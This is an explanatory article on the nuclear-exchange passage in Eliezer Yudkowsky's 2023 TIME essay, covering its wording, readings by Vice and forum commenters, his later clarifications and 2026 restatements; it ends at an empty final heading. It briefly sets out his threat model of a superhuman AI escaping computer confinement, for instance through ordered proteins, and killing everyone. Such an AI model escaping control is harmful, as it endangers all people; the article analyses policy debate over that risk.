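# The nuclear-exchange passage in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Time essay and the dispute over its meaning

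## The essay and the exact wording of the passage

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it, and has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The essay called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce frontier AI models.

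One sentence near the end of Yudkowsky's list of proposals mentions a nuclear exchange, meaning a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons. Some readers took this sentence ("the passage") as a call for nuclear war. Yudkowsky denied within two days that it was one, and people have argued about it since.

He wrote the essay in reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, and on experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside auditors could check. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for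 a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff stressed that the request did not cover AI research in general or any product already on the market. They suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, because most researchers treat the amount of computation in a run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories when it reported on Yudkowsky's essay, and the total later passed 31,000.

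Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He called the six-month pause better than nothing and expressed respect for the people who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His own proposals go furthest beyond the letter on what should happen if a country refuses to stop, which the letter does not address.

### The argument and the list of measures

Yudkowsky argues that AI becomes dangerous once it is smarter than people, and that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing. He expects that, by default, a system past that point would not do what people want or care about them, because nobody yet knows how to build in that care. He also expects that it would not stay confined to computers, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, which would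 give an AI on the internet a way to act on the physical world. He thinks people could in principle survive such a system, but that this would take new science and careful preparation, that the work could well last thirty years or more, and that it would have to succeed on the first serious attempt because failure would leave nobody to make a second. He says many researchers who expect a catastrophe carry on because each assumes the others would continue without them. He therefore wants the rest of humanity to impose an indefinite, worldwide halt, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

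Yudkowsky predicts extinction if somebody builds a "too-powerful AI, under present conditions". He does not claim that every large training run would produce one, but if nobody can tell beforehand which runs would, that is a reason to stop them all.

The proposals come in this order:

1. An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. If the United States goes first, China needs to see that the Americans are not after an advantage. Yudkowsky would consider one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, and would drop it if it complicated matters.
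2. The closure of all large GPU clusters, the big groups of linked AI chips on which developers train such models, and an end to all large training runs.
3. A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. The ceiling falls over the years, because better algorithms extract the same ability from less computation and a fixed limit would let through stronger and stronger models.
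4. Immediate agreements between countries, so that the forbidden work does not simply move abroad.
5. Tracking of every GPU sold.
6. The airstrike clause. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement (a non-signatory) is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
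7. A rule of presentation: governments should frame none of this as a conflict between national interests, and should treat talk of arms races as foolish.
8. The passage.

Much of this is familiar regulation, though severe, and the pause letter had also asked for large pools of computing power to be tracked. Only the airstrike clause, at the end of a paragraph, involves military force. The nuclear-exchange passage comes at the end of the next paragraph, after two sentences about national interests and arms races, and Yudkowsky wrote nothing to connect it to the airstrike. Readers who see both can infer how a nuclear exchange might start. A nuclear-armed country builds a datacenter, the allies bomb it, and the country perhaps responds with nuclear weapons. The passage alone, as it might appear in a screenshot, doesn't explain how the exchange would start.

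### The passage, clause by clause

The wording of the passage is not in doubt. When the essay was new, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum shared it in a link post titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All* and quoted the passage in the same words as later copies. The only difference nearby is in the sentence that rules out exceptions for governments and militaries, which includes the words "for anyone, including" in the link post but not in the later copies.

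The passage opens with an instruction to governments, "Make it explicit in international diplomacy", and both of its clauses depend on that opening. Grammatically, Yudkowsky is recommending that governments announce the content of the two clauses.

In the first clause, the priority clause, Yudkowsky writes that governments should make it known that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". A full exchange is one in which the two sides use most of their arsenals. Yudkowsky ranks extinction by AI as the worse outcome to allow, but he attaches no likelihood to either. Someone who thinks AI extinction is very unlikely could accept the ranking without changing any other opinion, just as a person can agree that an asteroid impact would be worse than a flood and still spend the money on flood defences. The ranking is also easy to accept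 for anyone who expects some people to survive a nuclear war, since extinction leaves no survivors.

The risk clause is about probability. It adds that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", and then a condition, "if that's what it takes to reduce the risk of large AI training runs". Several details of the wording matter here:

- "Some risk" has no size. It could mean one chance in ten thousand or one in three, and nothing else in the essay narrows it down.
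- The word "full" is gone. In this clause the exchange could be of any scale.
- The condition limits the commitment. If diplomacy or the tracking of chips is enough to prevent the runs, the clause gives no reason to accept any nuclear risk at all.
- To "run some risk" of an event ordinarily means to put up with the chance of it while pursuing something else. A surgeon runs a risk of bleeding; nobody would put it that way about a surgeon who meant to cause it.

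The phrase "the risk of large AI training runs" could mean the chance that such runs take place or the danger they pose if they do. The difference matters little, because on either reading the allied countries accept some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce another risk.

Agreeing with the first clause also does not commit anyone to a particular policy under the second. If *E* is the loss from extinction and *N* the loss from a nuclear exchange, the priority clause amounts to *E* > *N*. Suppose that bombing a datacenter lowers the probability of extinction by *a* and raises the probability of an exchange by *b*. On a simple reckoning of expected losses, the strike is worth it only if *aE* > *bN*. The passage contains no estimate of *a*, *b* or how far *E* exceeds *N*, so two governments could both endorse it word for word and disagree about every actual case.

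Yudkowsky does not say in either clause who would fire first, and "exchange" means only that both sides would fire. He does not tell any government, here or elsewhere in the essay, to use a nuclear weapon. The only attack he proposes is the airstrike. Adding the word "conventional" would have ruled out one hostile reading, though few people who hear of an airstrike on a building think of a nuclear bomb.

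A common paraphrase has Yudkowsky calling a nuclear exchange preferable to a completed training run. It takes the nuclear exchange from the priority clause and the training run from the risk clause and compares them directly, which the passage does not do. Yudkowsky ranks extinction as worse than nuclear war, and he is willing to accept only a risk of nuclear war, not the war itself, for fewer training runs. Critics could argue from his other premises that a training run would lead to extinction, but that inference draws on the essay as a whole and needs its own defence.

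The airstrike clause comes closer to the paraphrase than the passage does. In it, Yudkowsky weighs a war against a breach of the moratorium and tells governments to fear the breach more, but he describes the war as "a shooting conflict between nations" and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The word "nuclear" first appears in the list of measures a few lines later, and a reader who still has the earlier comparison in mind will easily combine the two into the paraphrase. Neither of Yudkowsky's sentences says what the paraphrase does.

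### From publication to the notes

The first clarifications followed within days of the essay.

- **22 March 2023.** This is the date on the pause letter's own page, although Yudkowsky described the letter a week later as published "today". Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) also gives 29 March as the day on which Bengio, the founder of that Quebec research institute, signed with hundreds of others. According to the Future of Life Institute, the letter was still under embargo when it began to circulate on social media, which probably accounts for the gap.
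- **29 March.** TIME published the essay at 6:01 in the evening, Eastern time. The note under Yudkowsky's byline introduced him as a decision theorist who leads research at MIRI and whom many regard as a founder of the field of AI alignment.
- **30 March.** Yudkowsky wrote a first note on Twitter, in answer to people who had described his proposal as a call for violence.
- **31 March.** In a second note he denied having suggested nuclear strikes and explained what he had meant by the passage.
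- **1 April.** He added a further post, which a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong called the "final addendum". The date comes from the timestamp that Twitter builds into the number of each post.

MIRI also put the text on its own blog because TIME's page was behind a paywall in some countries, and copies went up on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Those copies include the notes of 30 and 31 March below the essay but leave out the post of 1 April, as the LessWrong commenter pointed out.

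## The reading that the passage endorses nuclear war

The people who accused Yudkowsky of endorsing nuclear war made three different claims. Some claimed he had proposed nuclear strikes, or the threat of them, against countries that kept developing AI. Some claimed he would rather have a nuclear war than advanced AI. Others claimed only that he would accept a risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs, which is roughly what he wrote.

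These claims need different evidence. A government that promises to defend an ally against a nuclear power accepts some risk of nuclear war without wanting one, and a person can believe nuclear war is the lesser of two evils without wanting anyone to start it. Readers nevertheless moved from one claim to another, sometimes within a few lines.

### Early comments and press reports

Much of the early argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Commenting there on the TIME essay on 30 March, David Mathers wrote that Yudkowsky wanted governments to commit in advance to attacking countries that allowed the construction of powerful AI, "including against nuclear powers". In a footnote he added that he was assuming this was what the talk of nuclear risk meant. Yudkowsky had not connected the airstrike to the nuclear exchange.

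In *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, posted the same day, the forum member titotal (2023) called the proposals brinkmanship, which means pressing an opponent by knowingly accepting a risk of war that neither side fully controls. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) In the comments on the TIME essay, titotal objected to risking nuclear war over "mere" training runs, and doubted that taking that risk made sense for anyone who put the chance of extinction by AI at 10 per cent. A commenter called justsaying thought that bombing Chinese data centres would be "suicidal". Both thought Yudkowsky was badly wrong about the danger. But they granted that the proposals made sense for someone as sure of catastrophe as he was, and neither said that he wanted nuclear war.

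Another commenter on the forum went further and accused Yudkowsky of "calling for literal nuclear strikes and great power war". Daniel Eth replied that Yudkowsky wanted a policy backed by whatever response enforcement required, "plausibly including nuclear", and that this was different from calling for nuclear strikes now. Eth still allowed that the enforcing side might use nuclear weapons, a possibility the essay never mentions.

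Some people who made the accusation withdrew it after rereading the text. One forum member called the proposal "nuclear blackmail" and compared it to China giving the United States three months to disband OpenAI or face a nuclear attack. The same person later granted that Yudkowsky more likely meant a threat to bomb datacentres with conventional weapons, but still thought this carried a high chance of nuclear war if the target was Russia or China. A LessWrong commenter also withdrew the claim that Yudkowsky had advocated nuclear attacks, having found only airstrikes and acts of war on a second reading, but still disliked the proposal.

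The accusation also circulated on Twitter. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a public copy of the corrections that Twitter users write for one another's posts, includes one proposed on 2 April, in which an anonymous user marked a tweet about the essay as factually wrong, saying that Yudkowsky had called for international treaties but not nuclear strikes. Twitter displays a correction only after enough users rate it helpful, and this one stayed at "needs more ratings".

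Several press reports led with the airstrike. Futurism reported that Yudkowsky wanted to "militantly put an end" to AI, "by any means necessary", and built up to a quotation of the airstrike clause. It left out the nuclear-exchange passage and did not mention nuclear weapons. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* is a repost of that report, also with bombing in the headline. (In a separate dispute, Yudkowsky rejects "bomb the data centers" as a summary of his view.) The trade publication Data Center Dynamics also took its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, from the airstrike clause. Apparently, an editor looking for the most alarming line in the essay could choose that clause over the nuclear-exchange passage.

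Ordinary readers might not have noticed the passage much either. A forum member called lilly sent the TIME essay to four friends who had no connection with effective altruism or AI work, and posted a summary of their reactions. One found it overwrought and another thought the tone a little over the top, but all four favoured some kind of safeguard or slowdown. The summary contains nothing about nuclear war. Four friends of one person are thin evidence, and they might have said more than lilly wrote down.

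### Vice's report

All three claims appear in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, whose headline attributes a preference to Yudkowsky. Vice wrote in its opening sentence that he had called on countries to "use the threat of nuclear war" to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), machine intelligence that matches or surpasses that of humans. A paragraph later, it wrote that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". It also described him as asking people to fear AI more than the likelihood that his proposed measures would cause a nuclear war, which is close to the claim about risk.

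Vice did quote the airstrike clause and both clauses of the passage in full in the middle of its report, and it connected them to its headline with an argument about escalation. Vice took the United States and China as the relevant countries, because both are racing to develop AI, and asserted that an airstrike by either on the other "would start a war, full stop". The Pentagon had shot down a Chinese balloon over American territory, so Vice found it hard to imagine a mild response to the bombing of a data centre in San Antonio. A full nuclear exchange between the two countries would kill billions of people and starve billions more by changing the climate. Vice concluded that Yudkowsky was "willing to kill potentially billions of people".

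The steps before that conclusion are Vice's own forecast; Yudkowsky did not write that the airstrike would bring on a nuclear war. If the forecast is right, bombing a datacentre in a nuclear-armed country would be a terrible policy, and it would be fair to call him reckless for entertaining it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* argued, much as Vice did, that billions of deaths were the only realistic outcome of the proposal. Another commenter, who also thought Yudkowsky too willing to risk billions of lives, replied that the proposal could plausibly stop large training runs instead.

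Vice's scenario also requires the United States or China to have stayed out of the agreement, since the airstrike clause concerns a country that has not joined. Yudkowsky's plan depends on China seeing that the Americans are not seeking an advantage. Vice called the idea of one nuclear superpower talking another out of AI "asinine". The idea may well be unrealistic, but whether China would join does not settle what Yudkowsky would want if a nuclear superpower refused.

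In one sentence Vice has him telling the great powers that they "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange". The word "full" comes from the priority clause, where it describes an outcome less bad than extinction. The willingness comes from the risk clause, where it covers only "some risk". Joined together, they make a commitment to go all the way to nuclear war, which neither clause contains. (Vice paraphrased loosely elsewhere too: Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power became a ceiling on "power draw", which is electricity.)

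The quoted readings and the words behind them line up as follows.

| Claim about Yudkowsky | How readers put it | Words in the essay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| He proposed nuclear strikes or the threat of them | Vice: "threaten to nuke countries"; a forum commenter: "literal nuclear strikes" | "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", read together with "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" |
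| He preferred nuclear war to advanced AI | Vice's headline: "Nuclear War Preferable" | "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" |
| He accepted a risk of nuclear war | titotal: "Nuclear brinksmanship" | "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" |

### The case for the reading

Vice's headline is more defensible than Yudkowsky's defenders tend to allow. The priority clause implies that a nuclear exchange is a lesser evil than AI extinction if governments can prevent only one of them. A defender will object that the headline replaces "AI extinction scenarios" with "advanced AI". But the two are close in Yudkowsky's own argument, since he predicted in TIME that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone and thinks nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce one.

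Comparing expected losses makes the argument stronger. Let *p* be the probability that a large training run, if nobody stops it, ends in extinction, and let *E* and *N* again be the losses from extinction and from a nuclear exchange. Allowing the run then has an expected loss of *pE*, so a nuclear exchange that prevented it would be the smaller loss whenever *pE* > *N*, or *p* > *N/E*. For someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as a nuclear exchange, this holds once the run has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone. The headline can therefore describe Yudkowsky's preferences even if he doesn't believe every run is fatal, as long as he thinks the chance is high and extinction is very much worse than nuclear war.

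This argument holds despite the words "some risk". Judged by expected losses, a strike on a datacentre is worth it if *aE* > *bN*. Even if the strike were certain to prevent an otherwise certain extinction (*a* = 1) and certain to start a nuclear war (*b* = 1), the condition would hold, because the priority clause puts *E* above *N*. A reader who accepts all of Yudkowsky's premises and compares expected losses in this way will find no risk of nuclear war too high. The commenter justsaying presumably had this in mind when granting, in the comments on the TIME essay, that near-certainty of doom would make it "worth massively increasing the risk of a nuclear war".

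The surrounding text also makes the hostile reading easier. When one forum member suggested that a "rogue datacenter" might belong to a terrorist group or some other private actor, another, Jason, pointed out that the mention of nuclear exchange probably affects how the phrase should be read. He asked why Yudkowsky would bring up nuclear war if the worry was "some random terrorist cell". A risk of nuclear exchange makes most sense if the opponent is a nuclear-armed state or has one for an ally, so a reader could reasonably think Yudkowsky had such a case in mind.

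Readers who consider extinction by AI a fantasy will interpret the sentence differently. Vice described current systems as "stochastic parrots", a phrase for programs that string words together without understanding them, and contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which exist and whose effects people have seen. If the extinction scenario isn't real, the policy would only stop some computers from training a model. On that assumption, "nuclear war preferable to advanced AI" is a natural description of the policy, though it does not describe what Yudkowsky believes.

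### Where the inference fails

Ranking two outcomes does not amount to recommending that anyone cause the better one, so none of this is a proposal for nuclear war. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* gives an example from moral philosophy. A philosopher might hold that a child's death in an accident is worse than the murder of an old person, all else being equal. Colleagues would not take this as support for killing old people to save children from accidents, because they assume other limits on what anyone may do. Yudkowsky could likewise mean his ranking sincerely and still think it wrong for any government to start a nuclear war.

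The arithmetic also depends on a choice that no government is likely to face, between a training run that goes ahead and a nuclear exchange that prevents it and thereby avoids extinction. A nuclear war would not reliably end AI development, because some clusters might survive, as might countries that took no part in the war, and the survivors could start again. If the exchange only lowers the probability of extinction from *p* to *q*, the gain to set against *N* is (*p* − *q*)*E*, which could be far smaller than *pE*. The essay doesn't argue that a nuclear war would keep anyone safe from AI. Yudkowsky asks governments for a treaty backed by enforcement, and he treats a nuclear exchange as a risk to accept if the treaty can't work otherwise.

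The claim about nuclear strikes has the least support, because the only attack Yudkowsky proposes is the airstrike. He arguably proposes a threat, since he wants governments to announce in advance what they will risk, but the threat would be to bomb a building. If nuclear weapons followed, the bombed country would presumably be the first to use them. Vice's "threaten to nuke" changes both the weapon and the side that uses it first. Yudkowsky does not expressly rule out first use of nuclear weapons by the allies, but that omission does not show that he proposed it.

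### The deleted reply about survivors

The best evidence that Yudkowsky would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AI comes from outside the essay. A Twitter user said he had alluded to nuclear risk and asked him how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI. A LessWrong commenter quoted his reply beneath *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*. Yudkowsky answered that there should be "enough survivors on Earth in close contact to form a viable reproductive ...", plus a safety margin and food that would not run out. As long as that was true, he added, there was still a chance of reaching the stars someday. The commenter said Yudkowsky later deleted the reply because he worried that some people would take it as advocating a nuclear first strike.

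The full wording of the reply and the reason for its deletion come from second-hand accounts. Devin Kalish, who was fairly sympathetic to the essay, provided partial confirmation on 5 April, referring in the forum discussion of the TIME essay to a "quite bad and now deleted tweet". Kalish described it as arguing that nuclear war was worth it to prevent AI, and expressed discomfort with its phrase about reaching the stars. Yudkowsky had therefore posted and deleted the reply by that date.

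Yudkowsky's reply goes further than the passage does. The question was about actual deaths rather than a risk of them, and about preventing AGI rather than extinction. He answered with a minimum number of survivors instead of a maximum number of deaths, and a population just large enough to sustain itself, even with room to spare, would be a tiny fraction of the people now alive. The commenter who quoted the reply saw no evidence that Yudkowsky was advocating a first strike, but thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. That seems right, provided one adds that he would accept it because, as Kalish pointed out, he expects a nuclear war to leave survivors and a misaligned AI to leave none.

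Other LessWrong commenters tried to soften the reply by comparing it with deterrence, in which states commit to terrible responses so that nobody provokes them. The commenter who had quoted the reply answered that committing to an act to make a threat credible is very different from preferring its outcome, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be stating a preference. His deleting the tweet doesn't show that he had changed his mind, since he reportedly did so because of how people would read it. But he was answering a question about what losses he could tolerate, and he didn't mention anyone launching a weapon. Vice's headline is a fairer summary of this reply than of the essay, though Vice quoted the essay and not the reply.

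## Yudkowsky's explanation of the passage

Yudkowsky responded to the talk of nuclear strikes in his second note on the TIME essay, on 31 March 2023. He described the situation he had in mind when he wrote the passage.

### The sequence of events in the note of 31 March

Put in order, the situation runs like this:

1. A group of countries, some with nuclear weapons, agrees to stop large training runs. Another country refuses to join.
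2. The allies announce well in advance that they will destroy any datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth, whoever owns it.
3. The country outside the agreement starts building one anyway. It may have nuclear weapons of its own, and it may threaten to use them if anybody attacks the site.
4. The allies destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons before it can do any harm.
5. The owner backs down, or it retaliates with nuclear weapons.

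The nuclear exchange comes only at the end, and the country that owned the datacenter starts it. To clarify this, Yudkowsky quoted his own phrase about running some risk of nuclear exchange and added "initiated by the other country" in square brackets. Those words are not in the essay, but he thought their meaning would be clear from any plain reading, unless somebody had already lied to the reader about what he had written.

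He also clarified that the allies would strike a dangerous datacenter, and would not attack a country that refused to sign but built no such datacenter. The forum member who spoke of "nuclear blackmail" had pictured something closer to an ultimatum, in which countries that disobeyed would be attacked with nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky wrote that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons "continues to make sense to me", and he saw no need to give it up in order to add "first use of GPU farms" to the list of forbidden things. Under his policy, the allies could therefore use only conventional weapons unless the other side used nuclear weapons first. But both sides fire in a nuclear exchange, so the passage implies that the allies might answer a nuclear attack in kind. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss such retaliation. Nuclear-armed countries already threaten it, and he presumably had nothing to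 add.

Yudkowsky also argued that if he had wanted the allies to use nuclear weapons first, he would have said so very clearly, because nobody should be vague about such a thing. This is fairly good evidence of his intentions. He had told governments outright to bomb a building and to fear a war less than a broken moratorium, so squeamishness would hardly have kept him from mentioning nuclear weapons. The argument is a weaker defence of the sentence itself, which is vague about who fires first.

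Yudkowsky did not explain the priority clause. When he quoted the passage in the note, he replaced that clause with an ellipsis, so the quotation goes from "Make it explicit" straight to the allied nuclear countries. His explanation therefore addresses the belief that he had proposed nuclear strikes, but not Vice's headline, which rests mainly on the omitted clause. He did not withdraw or soften his view that extinction is worse than nuclear war, and the example he gave next depends on it.

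### "Some risk" and certain retaliation

In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China have come to believe that large training runs carry some risk of killing everyone, including their own populations. Russia then starts to build a large GPU farm. He writes that the allies would not think it in their interest to let the work continue, even if a nuclear response to a strike on the farm were "a true and certain fact".

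This seems at first to conflict with "some risk", a phrase people don't usually use when the outcome is certain. Within the same note, Yudkowsky states his intended reading in terms of a datacenter owner who only threatens retaliation and may be bluffing, but his Russian example rules out a bluff.

Both statements can be true if the passage is about announcing the policy and the Russian example is about what to do after a country has defied it. The chance that the policy ends in nuclear retaliation is the chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the warning and builds, multiplied by the chance that the allies then strike and the chance that the country answers with nuclear weapons. In the Russian example the last two are certain, so the overall risk equals the chance of defiance, which a warning that other countries believe could keep low. If that chance were one in fifty, governments adopting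 the policy would run a one in fifty risk of nuclear retaliation, even though retaliation would be certain once they had to carry the policy out. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out this distinction, but it fits his insistence on an early warning.

The example remains just as drastic. A government that adopted the policy because the overall risk looked small would have to send the planes even once retaliation had become certain. Some LessWrong commenters had defended Yudkowsky's deleted reply about survivors as a deterrent commitment, but the Russian example makes that defence hard to sustain. In the note, which is still available, Yudkowsky writes that the allies, given their beliefs about AI, would prefer the strike even with retaliation already certain, and he shares those beliefs.

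The allies in the example are less sure of catastrophe than Yudkowsky is. They believe only that there is "some risk" of annihilation, so the uncertain outcome is now extinction by AI rather than nuclear war. By the earlier calculation of expected losses, a strike is worth it only if *aE* > *bN*. The added probability of a nuclear exchange, *b*, is 1 if retaliation is certain and leads to an exchange. Suppose that destroying the datacenter lowers the probability of extinction by five percentage points (*a* = 0.05). Extinction then has to be more than twenty times as bad as the exchange, whereas Yudkowsky claimed in the priority clause only that it is worse. If the exchange killed a billion people, counting present lives wouldn't be enough to justify the strike, because the world's population is only about eight times that. The allies would have to give weight to future generations, expect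 a smaller war, or think the datacenter more dangerous. Yudkowsky doesn't have this difficulty because he expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone.

He also leaves open how large the retaliation would be, so "certain retaliation" would not necessarily mean a full exchange. Russia might destroy one airbase or most of the allies' cities, and the allies might or might not fire back.

Yudkowsky's explanation is milder than Vice's report about who would use nuclear weapons first, but it goes further than the essay's original sentence about how much risk he would accept. Someone who had read only the essay could have taken "some risk" to mean a small one. Given the example in his note, it is hard to name a probability of retaliation that he would consider too high.

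### Why he wanted the policy announced

Yudkowsky said all this openly because he believes wars begin when countries do not know what will make others use force. He blamed both world wars on this uncertainty. In the Russian example, Russia has promised a nuclear response to any conventional attack and thinks the promise has deterred the allies, but they have decided that they must bomb the GPU farm regardless. Russia builds the farm, the allies strike it, and Russia responds with nuclear weapons. Russia might never have started building if it had known what the allies would do.

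The passage opens with "Make it explicit in international diplomacy" so that other countries know what would provoke an attack. Yudkowsky argued that the allies should announce their intentions even if the GPU farm were harmless, because Russia has to plan around what the allies believe and will do, whether or not the allies are right. Someone who considers the extinction scenario nonsense could accept this argument.

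An announcement would deter Russia only if Russia believed it and cared more about avoiding the strike than about finishing the datacenter or being seen to give in. Yudkowsky hedged this part with "unless I'm really missing something", though he sounds very sure of himself in the rest of the note.

Some critics had objected that most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky did not dispute this. He called it extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike a non-signatory, though he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He proposed it anyway because he thought a plan that needed every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. In his view, a coalition willing to bomb a non-signatory's GPU farm and risk nuclear retaliation could perhaps keep everyone alive even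 if Russia refused to take part.

Without the risk clause, any nuclear-armed country could exempt itself from the ban by threatening to retaliate. Several of these countries are also among those best able to pay for a frontier datacenter, so the strongest countries could ignore the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky's essay describes.

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. In TIME he had written that such a change of policy would make him and his partner hold each other and say that a miracle had happened. In the note he said more bluntly that he expected everyone to die. He called the policy a horrible last resort and said he had spent twenty years trying to give the world other options. He still proposed it sincerely, and thought a coalition of nuclear countries could choose to do it if enough people woke up one day and decided that they wanted to live. He was describing what he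 believed survival would take, with little hope that any government would act on it.

On 1 April, about an hour and a quarter after the post that a LessWrong commenter called the "final addendum", Yudkowsky posted about the essay again. An anonymous contributor cited this later post in a proposed correction in Birdwatch Archive, to support the statement that Yudkowsky had not called for nuclear strikes.

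### Restatements from 2023 to 2026

*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* reproduces a six-minute talk he gave in 2023 with only a few days' notice. He returned to the subject at greater length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay he wrote after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Most of the essay is about the difference between law and individual violence, but it also contains a new version of the nuclear argument.

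| | Essay of 29 March 2023 | Note of 31 March 2023 | TED talk, 2023 | Essay of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country that builds the datacenter | Unnamed | Russia | Unnamed | North Korea |
| Means of destroying it | Airstrike | Conventional weapons | Not specified | Conventional weapons |
| Who uses nuclear weapons first | Not specified | The country attacked | Not mentioned | The country attacked |
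| Chance of nuclear use | "Some risk" | Certain, in the example | Not mentioned | Unlikely, in his opinion |
| Prospects of the policy | Would be a miracle | Not expected | Not expected | Hard, but past arms control offers hope |

In the TED talk, Yudkowsky asked for an international coalition willing to risk a "shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored datacenter run by a country outside the agreement. The phrase about a shooting conflict comes almost unchanged from the essay's airstrike clause. He left out the nuclear-exchange passage and did not mention nuclear weapons. Being willing to risk war includes risking nuclear war if the other country has nuclear weapons, so he had not retreated from his position, but a listener who knew nothing of the dispute would probably not have thought of that possibility. He called the proposal his "best bad take" and said he had no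 realistic plan.

The host afterwards asked Yudkowsky whether he drew a line anywhere, or whether anything was justifiable to prevent the outcome he feared. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think "anything" would work. He said prevention would take states and international agreements ultimately backed by force, and he described using force on countries outside the agreement as the more extreme measure. Neither of them mentioned nuclear war.

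By 2026 MIRI had a draft treaty online. Yudkowsky summarised it as putting all the expensive specialised chips for training and running large AIs into a limited number of datacenters, for use only under international supervision. In the TIME essay, he had wanted every large cluster closed. The treaty would instead let some keep running under inspection and forbid datacenters that inspectors could not access.

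That is why North Korea has to steal its chips in the example Yudkowsky gives in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. North Korea, which he says people believe to have around 50 nuclear bombs, uses the stolen chips to build an unmonitored datacenter. He says diplomats should sincerely tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that it must shut the datacenter down or lose it to conventional weapons. If North Korea ignores the warning, the allies destroy the datacenter. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since "that wouldn't end well for them" and they probably know it. But he doesn't think the allies should let North Korea "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth" because they fear such a response.

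Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing what the allies would do after a nuclear attack when he says it would end badly for North Korea, but he doesn't specify which weapons they would use.

North Korea is an easier case than Russia in almost every respect. It has a much smaller arsenal, it has stolen the chips, and it is breaking up an arrangement that already works, whereas Russia was refusing to join one. Retaliation is also unlikely, while in the Russia example it was certain. Many people who would never accept a strike on Russia might accept this one. But the principle is the same, and nothing in the essay suggests that a bigger arsenal would change Yudkowsky's answer. China is on the allies' side in both examples, so neither resembles the US-China war that Vice imagined.

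Yudkowsky's 2026 essay contains a new version of the priority clause, with a different comparison. He wants the great powers to make clear, to one another and to non-signatories, that they are "more terrified of machine superintelligence killing everyone on Earth" than reluctant to use military force to prevent it. The 2023 version compared human extinction from AI with a full nuclear exchange. The new wording would be much harder to turn into a headline about preferring nuclear war. He still applies the old ranking to North Korea, saying he would sooner face a nuclear attack by it than let it break the ban.

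Yudkowsky defended the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons much more warmly in 2026 than in 2023, when he had written only that it made sense to him. He now called it one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War and said that he was proud of it as a human being. He rejected "nuking datacenters" as a fabricated quotation, and argued that there was "absolutely no reason" to do such a thing when a conventional missile would be enough. He also wrote that life on Earth should go on in the ordinary sense of the words, and that escaping death by machine superintelligence was not all that mattered. The tone is quite different from that of the deleted 2023 reply, which gave a minimum number of survivors. The two views are consistent, because wanting ordinary life to continue doesn't settle whether to choose nuclear war over extinction.

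Yudkowsky also strengthened his case for clear warnings by replacing the bare mention of two world wars with two specific episodes, which he presented as what some historians think. On one view, Hitler read Britain's warnings over Poland himself, without the help of professional diplomats, and mistook their polite wording for weakness. A similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990. These episodes fit his argument better than the First World War does, because in both a government may have missed a warning that others had phrased too softly. Yudkowsky also said he mentioned airstrikes because critics would otherwise have accused him of forgetting that somebody might have to enforce the treaty.

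He had also become more hopeful, and no longer wrote that he expected everyone to die. He argued that sceptics in the 1940s and 1950s had thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons, and that they had been wrong for at least some decades. The United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on this despite hating each other. He also described telling the people behind a proposed American ban on new datacenters that a superintelligence could kill them as easily from a datacenter abroad. They later added limits on exporting GPUs, and he was amazed that his words might have had any effect. By 2026 he was calling his policy "obvious and sensible", having called it extraordinary and horrible in 2023.

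He mentioned in the same essay that TIME had given him only one day to write the original, because it would not have been topical later. He brought this up while discussing the airstrike clause, not as an excuse for loose wording. He said he thought he had written that clause quite carefully, but he made no such claim about the sentence on a nuclear exchange.

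## Which critics accepted the explanation

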